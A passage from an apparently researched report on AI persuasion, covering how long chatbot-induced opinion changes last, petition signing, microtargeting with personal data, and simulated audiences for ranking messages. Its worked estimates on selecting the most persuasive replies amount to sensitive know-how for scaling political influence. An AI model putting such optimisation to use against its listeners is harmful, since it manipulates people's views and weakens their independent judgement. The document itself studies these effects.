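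| Persuader | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI systems were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The AI systems had kept 14% of their effect and the humans had kept 5%, but the human figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 25%.

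The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so they had not committed in advance to running it or to a way of analysing it, but they reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments. About the same share of listeners from the AI and human conversations returned for the follow-up, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

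Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness or a passing mood. The follow-up can't distinguish opinions that changed and then changed back from opinions that never really changed.

Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. The charity kept the money from the first round, but the experiment did not show that it had gained regular donors.

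### Why some effects last longer

In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up two sets of conversations with GPT-4o after one month and found that 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The later experiments found that far more remained, so most of the fading probably happens early. But the two projects used different models and partly different issues, so their results may not lie on a single curve.

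Changes in belief about conspiracy theories seem to fade much less. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two months later, belief had changed by only another 0.03 points (interval −2.24 to 2.31).

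Those exact figures come from the original version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal published a notice about errors in the public dataset and inconsistent rules for screening participants. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data under the same title, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying abstract still reports a drop in belief of about 20% that remained after two months.

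Two other experiments found no fading after two weeks, which is a much easier test. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), with 400 participants, reports an effect of 0.187 points both immediately and 14 days later, but the margin of error is wide enough that about half the effect could have disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but it tested only about fifty people.

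The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. People keep hearing arguments about taxes and policing from politicians, newspapers and friends, and these can undo a change of opinion. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory because a chatbot has rebutted her own evidence has less reason to return to it. She may also have learned to question similar claims. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments suggesting that one conversation can make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events.

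How carefully people think about an argument might also affect how long persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, and that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little chance to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but the study did not find this. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to discuss a policy issue or a conspiracy theory and then followed both groups for the same time, so the explanations remain guesses.

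### Whether today's leader still leads

For choosing among replies, the average rate of fading matters less than whether today's best replies are still the best later. Suppose a model writes sixteen replies whose effects on opinion average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a perfect judge of the immediate effect picks the top one. A month later, the average reply has kept 40% of its effect, about the same share as in the Levers follow-up. The table compares three ways the effects could fade.

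| How the replies fade | Correlation of immediate and lasting effects | Lasting gain from picking today's best | Lasting gain from picking the later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply keeps exactly 40% | 1.00 | 0.7 pp | 0.7 pp |
| The share kept varies, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points | 0.37 | 0.7 pp | 1.9 pp |
| The share varies as much, but falls by 5 percentage points for each extra point of immediate effect | −0.11 | −0.3 pp | 1.6 pp |

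If the effects of all replies fade at the same rate, the replies keep the same ranking and the gain shrinks at that rate too. A campaign can then ignore fading when it chooses a reply, and needs to account for it only when deciding whether the reply is worth the money.

When the share varies, the judge's ρ for the lasting outcome drops from 1 to 0.37. A modest difference in fading has a large effect because it applies to the whole 10 points, while the replies initially differed by only about 1 point. The judge's gain stays at 0.7 points, because the reply that works best immediately is as likely as any other to last. But a judge that could predict the lasting effect would gain 1.9 points, so this one misses most of the available improvement.

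Selection does harm if the effects of the strongest replies fade fastest. An 11-point reply that keeps 35% of its effect leaves 3.85 points, while a 10-point reply that keeps 40% leaves 4. This might happen if a pushy reply gets people to agree mainly to end the conversation. Extra computation would then increase the loss, from 0.3 points when selecting among sixteen replies to about 0.5 among a hundred.

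The best evidence that rankings last comes from the 2026 follow-up, where the AI systems led the human persuaders at both measurements. That is reassuring, but the two groups started more than five points apart, and replies from a single model are much closer together. The eight prompts in the Levers experiments would make a better test. Their average effects had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points in the third study. If every effect faded to 40% of its initial size after a month, the standard deviation would still be about 0.8 points. With 2,000 returning listeners per prompt, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.45 points, which should be precise enough to show whether the prompts had kept roughly the same order.

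### From opinions to signatures

Opinions can also fail to predict what people do a few minutes later. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI systems to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, and conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

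In the first experiment, participants who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a control group who had discussed a neutral topic. They also gave an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, about 8p, to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, which used newer models and different prompts, the effect on signing was 19.7 points. The AI systems had less effect on a tedious task in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money. Persuasion added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

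The conversations' effects on people's opinions of a petition were only weakly correlated with their effects on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight prompts in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few data points the estimates are rough. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79 respectively, so a fairly strong positive correlation is still possible.

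The results are more telling for one prompt, which asked the AI for facts and evidence about the issue, much like the prompt that had worked best in the Levers experiments. In the first experiment it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but gained about the same number of signatures. In the second experiment it was again among the best at changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best prompt, which let the AI combine all the other strategies. A developer who had chosen the facts prompt for its ratings would have gained 7.5 fewer signatures per hundred people than with the best prompt.

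The same pattern held for how much participants said they had learned. Conditions in which they reported learning more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment, but the correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. This is another reason not to use the number of factual claims as a general measure of persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. In exploratory analyses, the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but gained signatures mostly among those who already did. A supporter may sign the petition yet give the same rating before and after the conversation, so a verifier that uses only ratings would count that conversation as a failure.

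Signing a petition is easy, and these participants were paid to talk to the AI. The results may not apply to harder choices, such as whether to vaccinate a child. The experiments also measured signing right after the conversation, so they don't show whether people would still have signed a month later.

An organisation that wants signatures can avoid the problem by testing appeals on signatures, which it can count within minutes. As a rough estimate from the eight prompts, the true effects of different appeals on signing might have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If half of the people asked would sign, which is the noisiest case, testing eight appeals on a panel of 1,600 people split among them and choosing the best performer would gain about 1.4 extra signatures per hundred people. Hackenburg and colleagues took a similar approach in the later contest with canvassers. They prompted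 the AI to give concrete facts about what each donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the petition experiments.

### The cost of waiting

A campaign that cares about opinion in ten months could wait and measure it then. But halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9 points.

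If a 1-point difference between drafts also shrank in proportion to the AI's effect, the panel in the earlier example would need about 100,000 readers per draft instead of 2,200. If 69% of readers came back, as in the 2026 follow-up, the campaign would have to recruit about 145,000 for each draft. The true number would probably be higher, because people's opinions change more for other reasons over ten months than over ten minutes.

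With a fixed budget, waiting can be worse than relying on the immediate rating. Suppose the campaign recruits 1,600 people, and the drafts' immediate effects average 10 points with a standard deviation of 1 point. Every draft keeps 15% of its effect. Choosing by immediate ratings gains 0.82 points immediately and about 0.12 later. Choosing by the later ratings gains only about 0.02 points later, because the remaining differences between drafts are too small for the panel to detect.

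The answer changes if some drafts keep much more of their effect than others. If the share kept has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and is unrelated to the size of the immediate effect, waiting gains about 0.2 points, while using immediate ratings still gains 0.12. So whether a campaign should wait depends on how much fading varies between messages, which nobody seems to have measured.

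Waiting also limits how often a campaign can learn from its results. In the year before an election, a campaign using immediate ratings could run a new panel every few days. If it measured outcomes after one month, it could complete about twelve rounds. With a five-month wait it could complete two, and with a ten-month wait only one. With a single round, it couldn't use successive elimination or test improved versions of the best drafts.

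Using a learned judge does not avoid this delay. Its developer could train it on opinions measured ten months after each conversation, but by then the model used in the conversations may be out of use and the public debate may have changed.

### Predicting the later outcome

Technology companies face a similar problem in predicting whether a change to a product will keep customers for years. Many use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on industry practice, describes a simple version called an autosurrogate, which takes the short-term effect on a measure and may multiply it by a conversion factor. A campaign could multiply each draft's immediate effect by 0.15. The forecast would be more realistic, but the same draft would still rank first because every score is multiplied by the same number.

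A surrogate index can change the ranking because it combines several short-term measures. Analysts fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from these measures, using past cases where they know both. They apply the formula to people in a new experiment and compare the predictions for the treatment and control groups. For persuasion, the index might include the immediate rating, how sure the listener feels, whether she can repeat the argument, and her opinion a week later.

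*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows the index, knowing which message a person received adds no information about the long-term outcome. The message must affect that outcome only through what the index measures. Comparability means that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

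The petition experiments show how surrogacy can fail, although signing was an immediate outcome. If a person's rating captured everything that mattered for signing, a prompt that raised ratings more should also have gained more signatures. The information prompt raised ratings more but didn't gain more signatures, so the other prompts must have encouraged signing in some way that the ratings didn't capture. An index might do better if it also included a question about whether people had made a plan to act, since a prompt that helped them make one was among the best for signatures. A question about how much they had learned would probably not help.

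Past data may not be comparable when they come from different subjects or persuaders. A formula fitted to conversations about conspiracy theories, where beliefs barely moved back, would badly overestimate how long changes in opinions on taxes last. Data from repeated conversations could also lead to overestimates. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers over 30,000 turns from people who discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks. It could help researchers study how opinions develop, but each new session may renew an effect that would otherwise have faded.

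Selection can also break comparability. A model that picks the highest-scoring of a thousand replies will tend to produce replies that are rare in the data behind the index, and the relationship estimated from that data may not hold for them. The developer can check by sending some listeners selected replies and others randomly chosen ones, then asking both groups for their opinions months later. If individual answers are as noisy as in the panel example, the developer would need about 26,000 returning listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting gain of 0.7 points.

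## Personal data: does knowing the listener help?

Even a campaign that waited ten months and measured the right outcome would learn only how a letter affects people on average. A common objection to testing messages is that people respond differently, so a letter that persuades a thousand strangers may annoy the woman about to read it. A more hopeful version of this idea is that a system could work out what would persuade her from her age, her politics and her reasons for her views, without testing on strangers. Both claims depend on how much people differ in which messages persuade them.

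### Average effects and effects on one person

An appeal's effect on one listener is its average effect on everyone (the general part) plus the difference between its effect on her and that average (the personal part). Suppose the general parts of sixteen appeals have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point (pp). The table shows the expected gain from choosing one of these appeals for a single listener, depending on how widely the personal parts vary. A perfect panel measures the general part exactly but provides no information about the personal part.

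| Spread of personal parts | Perfect panel's accuracy (ρ) for one listener | Gain from the panel alone | Gain if data also explain 10% of the personal variation | Gain from knowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 0.89 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 1 pp | 0.71 | 1.8 pp | 1.9 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 2 pp | 0.45 | 1.8 pp | 2.1 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 4 pp | 0.24 | 1.8 pp | 2.8 pp | 7.3 pp |

So the objection is only partly right. In the bottom row, a test on other people barely predicts how this listener will respond, but the panel's favourite still gains 1.8 points on average, because the personal part is as likely to help as to hurt. Choosing by panel misses most of the available gain.

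If people respond alike, tests on others transfer well and personal data adds little. Personal data could add a lot if people differ greatly, but then it is hard to find out what works on whom. Researchers can't observe an appeal's effect on one person, so they have to compare its effects on different groups, which takes far more people than measuring its average effect. For example, if the effect differs between two halves of a sample by half its average size, detecting that difference takes about sixteen times as many people.

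### Whether people respond alike

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that nearly everyone moves at least slightly towards the side that new information supports, and that messages rarely if ever backfire. In an earlier manuscript of the book, he makes the stronger claim that people move in the same direction by about the same amount. His dissertation, Coppock (2016), reports 20 survey experiments in which people changed their minds slightly, whatever their background, initial beliefs or ideology. People on the left and right can therefore both move towards a policy while remaining as far apart as before.

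If this holds for every appeal, the one that ranks first with a panel should also rank first with other audiences. But the evidence compares groups, and comparing pensioners with students wouldn't show whether two pensioners with the same politics respond differently to the same letter.

Some people can also be easier to persuade than others even when the same message works best on everyone. In the Levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Some of that gap may come from the rating scale, since someone who already agrees has little room to move up. A campaign could use people's initial views to decide whom to talk to, but knowing those views would help it choose among sixteen replies only if different replies work best on people who disagree.

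### Choosing among finished messages

A system can use personal data to write better candidates, which raises their average effect or their spread (σ), or to judge the candidates better, which raises ρ. The clearest test of judging is a 2022 experiment with ordinary video ads by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, published in 2023. MIT News describes the results in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

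In a sample of more than 23,000 people, the researchers showed some participants ads about a US immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom, then tested its choices on more than 5,000 new people. Matching ads to a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that had done best overall. Matching on several characteristics added nothing more. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

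These results suggest that groups respond somewhat differently to the same messages, and that simple data can capture some of the difference. Noise may partly explain why more personal data didn't help. In the earlier example, a campaign tested eight drafts on 1,600 people and gained 0.82 points. Suppose each draft's effect also varies between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around its average. If the campaign split its readers into two equal groups and chose a draft for each, giving each group's results only as much weight as their noise justified, the gain would rise only to 0.86 points. With sixteen groups, each would have only twelve or thirteen readers per draft, and the gain over using no personal data would be less than 0.01 points. Tappin and colleagues had a much larger sample, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

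### Writing a message for one reader

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested written messages instead. Its 8,587 participants included a control group and people who read a short message written by GPT-4. The message was generic, tailored to between one and nine of the reader's real characteristics, or tailored to characteristics the reader didn't have. The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points.

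| Issue | Generic | Tailored correctly | Tailored incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic messages had about twice the effect of the incorrectly tailored ones, so GPT-4's use of the data did make a difference. But the correctly tailored messages didn't beat the generic ones. The P-value for that comparison (0.226) implies a 95% interval from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a small benefit is still possible. Messages tailored to nine characteristics did no better than messages tailored to one.

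Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may not depend on the reader's characteristics, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe or stereotyped their members. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that their result doesn't rule out successful personalisation by AI.

Other studies have found benefits from matching messages to a person's psychological profile. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that matched messages had more influence than generic ones across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports a consistent benefit from matching political ads to personality. In a simulation based on its data, better matching would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. But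 "persuaded" here means that people rated the ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of the scale, not that they changed their opinions.

### GPT-4 in live debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assigned 900 people to short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

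| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement, compared with a human who had no personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

In the first row, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the data. Comparing the first row with the second isolates the value of the data, and the paper originally reported that the difference between them was statistically significant (P = 0.04).

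An *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds of greater agreement when GPT-4 had personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). Each version of GPT-4 debated only about 150 people, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

Few other studies can settle whether personal data helps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders, and this study was the only one in which the AI had personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared several kinds of AI persuasion and reported no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic message.

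### Personal data in the Levers experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants in the Levers experiments, and tested both uses of personal data. They tried three methods.

- **Prompting.** The persuading model received the participant's initial rating and her own explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** About half of the conversations used to train the persuading model came with this information and nine further details, including age, education, party and how important the participant considered the issue.
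- **A personalised judge.** The reward model that chose among candidate replies trained on the same kinds of data. In live conversations, the researchers randomly gave it the participant's details half the time.

Prompting and fine-tuning test whether personal data helps a model write persuasive messages, while the judge tests whether it helps select them. Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect was about the same size for each method and never exceeded 1 point. By comparison, asking the model for facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to persuade.

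This is the best evidence that personal data adds little to political persuasion, but 0.43 points is not trivial for selection. The judge added only 0.80 points to the commercial models in the third study. If the participant's details improved its choices by about 0.43 points, they would account for a substantial part of the gain it could achieve.

The comparison may also understate the value of knowing the listener, because a model without personal data still learns about her during the conversation. If she says she worries about household bills, it can respond to that. The researchers found that conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the listener, although conversations also contain more information.

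Personal data may matter more when a persuader has little space. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which argument to use. A system that can make dozens of claims has less need to choose.

### Longer histories and repeated contact

Demographic details are crude compared with months of conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested a shorter history by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, another used a detailed survey, and a third had no personal information.

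People noticed the personalisation but didn't respond to it much. They felt no closer to the personalised chatbots than to the ordinary one, and were no more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, they reported being less receptive to advice from both personalised versions, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with memory had no stored data to use yet, so its drop was probably caused by the instructions to personalise, not the data. By the end, people who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group did, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

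Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people were willing to take advice, not whether they moved towards a chosen position, and five days is a short history. Results from automated tests look more favourable. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports much stronger persuasion when a model can see the listener's full profile, but the scores came from a judge model, which may rate a reply higher for mentioning the listener's job or family even if a real person would find it intrusive.

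Repeated contact would also let a system learn from its own attempts. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that remembers which strategies have worked on a person, how much she seems to trust it and what concessions she has made. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) instead uses a user's history to try to predict what will persuade that user.

Learning about one person this way is slow. Suppose one strategy works 10 points better on her than another, and each conversation's result has 20 points of noise. A system would need about 22 conversations with each strategy to identify the better one 95% of the time. If the difference were 5 points, it would need about 87 with each. Her views and patience would also change along the way, so later conversations wouldn't test the strategies under the same conditions as earlier ones.

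### Where people may differ more

Nearly all the large experiments concern public policy, where the same facts bear on everyone's decision. A new fact about school meals gives most people a reason to shift their views in the same direction. Whether someone should change jobs, leave a partner or buy a tent depends much more on their circumstances. An argument about career prospects is useless to someone about to retire, even if it did well on a panel.

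In these cases, personal data would supply facts that the argument needs, not just a guess about which tone will appeal to the listener. Moore and colleagues' policy game is closer to this situation. In that game, o3 was more persuasive when it had information about what listeners knew and valued, though the samples were small.

Purchases may also vary more from person to person. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that marketing researchers have consistently found targeted campaigns much more effective than broad ones. Sellers have better feedback too. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling products can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while reliable information about voters' attitudes and choices is much harder to get.

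Larger differences would also make the value of personal data easier to test. A panel can't test a message written for one person, but a developer can randomly give the system personal data in half of its conversations and compare the average results. If the results were as noisy as those in the Levers experiments, detecting a gain of 0.43 points would take about 40,000 conversations, and detecting a gain of 3 points about 800. This experiment would show whether personal data help on average, but not which of sixteen replies would work best on a particular person. To estimate that before the person reads a reply, the developer needs a stand-in, such as a language model that imitates that person.

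## Simulated audiences: prediction and exploitation

A language model that imitates a reader can process a letter about a tax and give an opinion in seconds, for about half a cent, and a developer can run thousands of these simulated readers at once. The developer can also get the same reader's opinion with and without the letter, then delete the letter and test the next one, which no experimenter can do with a person. A simulated audience is nearly as fast and cheap as a unit test, but its accuracy is much less certain.

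### Building a simulated listener

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a 58-year-old nurse who rents her home and usually votes Labour, and ask the model how that person would rate the tax after reading the letter. The developer repeats this for a few hundred profiles that together resemble the electorate, asks again without the letter, and subtracts the second average rating from the first.

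A short profile leaves out most of what matters about a person, so some researchers put a long interview or a full set of survey answers into the prompt. Others fine-tune the model on what people said in past experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their data contained 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that, on studies left out of training, the model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

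In all of these methods, the language model decides how far an argument should move the listener. A developer can instead specify a rule for this. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took their rules from psychology and economics and applied them to criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A prosecutor reveals evidence in stages, and a simulated court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty. One of the rules, Grether's model, is

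new belief ∝ (strength of evidence)^β × (old belief)^α.

When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Suppose the court puts the chance of guilt at 20% and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule raises the chance to 50%. A court that gives evidence too little weight (β = 0.5) would raise it to only 33%, and one that gives its old belief too little weight (α = 0.5) would raise it to 67%.

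Large models could follow such rules when Cheng and colleagues described them in the prompt, but small models often couldn't. Training a small model by reinforcement learning cut its errors by 26.5% for values of α, β and similar settings not used in training. This shows that a model can imitate a given kind of listener, but the developer still has to know which kinds are common among real people.

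### Predicting experiments and predicting people

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants in representative US samples. GPT-4 simulated the participants using simple profiles. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and its predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

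Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature*. There, the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, found 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings, with weaker results on complex social issues.

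Predicting a group's average answer is easier than predicting one person's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then built a simulation of each person. They have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The table shows how often each method matched the person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

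| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on a demographic profile predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. It did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games with real money, where the simulations were too rational.

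These results concern opinions people already hold, and a simulation could reproduce those perfectly but still misjudge what would change them. Park and colleagues also simulated five published experiments. Simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects, and adding the interviews and surveys removed only about 46% of the exaggeration (95% interval 27 to 73%). Stanford University (2025) lists other faults of simulated participants, including answers that vary too little or flatter the questioner.

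Some of these faults wouldn't matter for choosing among drafts. If a simulator doubles every effect, the same draft still comes first. If its simulated readers like the tax more than real voters do, every draft's score rises by the same amount. Only errors that depend on the wording can spoil the choice, because they raise some drafts' scores more than others'.

### Ranking similar messages

A correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would predict the effects of sixteen letters about the same tax. The experiments covered different subjects, and some treatments had much larger effects than others, so a forecaster could do well just by recognising which kinds of treatment work. That would help less with the letters, which are much more alike.

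Suppose effects across the experiments had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (pp). A correlation of 0.85 would then mean that the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of about 3.1 pp. With errors of that size on sixteen letters whose true effects had a standard deviation of 1 pp, its correlation with those effects would be only 0.31. The correlation might be higher, because some errors would be the same for every letter on the tax and would cancel out, or lower, if the simulator can't detect the small differences in wording that matter to readers.

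The published version of the GPT-4 study has some evidence on this from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower there, though about as high as those for pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts isn't a high standard for political messages, since campaign professionals predict the effects of such messages no better than the public does.

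Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They collected pairs of tweets that a company had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but very different numbers of likes, and asked models which had done better. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 57.3% of the time, and Llama-3-70B 50.1%. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three million tweets reached 78.8%.

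If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, a verifier with accuracy ρ puts a random pair in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. GPT-4o's 57.3% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.23, but it would have ordered a smaller share of ordinary pairs correctly, because the test included only pairs with a large gap in likes. Newer models may do better. The fine-tuned model shows that the wording contained evidence GPT-4o missed, but that model was trained on millions of real outcomes. Likes are free to collect, unlike changes of opinion, for which they are only a proxy.

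Changes of opinion may be even harder to predict. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Anthropic in which models' ratings of arguments did not correlate well with how persuasive people found them.

### What a simulator is worth in respondents

Nobody seems to have published a simulator's ρ for similar drafts on one political issue. But it is possible to work out what a given ρ would be worth. In the panel example, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp and individual answers have 20 pp of noise, so testing each draft on n people gives an accuracy of 1/√(1 + 400/n). Solving for n gives the number of respondents per draft that a simulator can replace:

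n = 400ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

| Simulator's accuracy (ρ) | Respondents replaced per draft | Gain from 16 drafts | Gain from 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.18 pp | 0.32 pp |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.53 pp | 0.97 pp |
| 0.5 | 133 | 0.88 pp | 1.62 pp |
| 0.7 | 384 | 1.24 pp | 2.27 pp |

A simulator with a ρ of 0.3 orders only 60% of pairs of drafts correctly, but it is as informative as 40 people per draft. Testing 1,000 drafts with that many people would take 40,000 people and cost $100,000 at $2.50 each. Scoring the same drafts with 100 simulated readers would cost $500, if each reader processes 500 tokens per draft at $10 per million tokens. With about 200 drafts, the simulator would match the 0.82 pp gain from the 1,600-person panel.

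Using more simulated readers would not raise these figures much. Simulated readers are all the same model with different profiles, so if the model overrates letters full of statistics, nearly all of them will too. These shared errors don't average out as the mostly separate errors of human readers do. Adding readers removes only the randomness in the model's answers, so ρ is still limited by the model's judgement.

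The last column also assumes that ρ holds for the highest-scoring of 1,000 letters, which a good result on ordinary drafts doesn't guarantee.

### Listeners that give in to repetition

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with people during conversations. GPT-5 argued with US adults about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each message from GPT-5. About half of the participants in this analysis barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back.

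The researchers tested three simulated listeners. The first was a language model with a plain prompt, and the second also had a description of how beliefs on the topic relate to each other in its prompt. The third kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a small graph of linked probabilities in which, for example, a stronger belief that short videos harm attention raises the belief that social media make people stupid. For this third listener, a language model splits each message into separate arguments and scores how strongly each argument bears on each belief. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

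Moore and colleagues tested whether the listeners responded to arguments at all by using a "naive" persuader that only stated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. On a 100-point scale, the two prompted listeners moved 7.6 and 9.8 points more for this persuader than for GPT-5, while the Bayesian listener moved 6.9 points less. In one case about internet censorship, the plainly prompted listener moved 0.3 points in response to GPT-5's arguments and 89 points in response to repetition.

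The researchers then ranked six persuaders, five current language models and the naive one, by how far they moved each listener.

| Simulated listener | Naive persuader's rank out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2nd |
| Prompt describing linked beliefs | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 6th |

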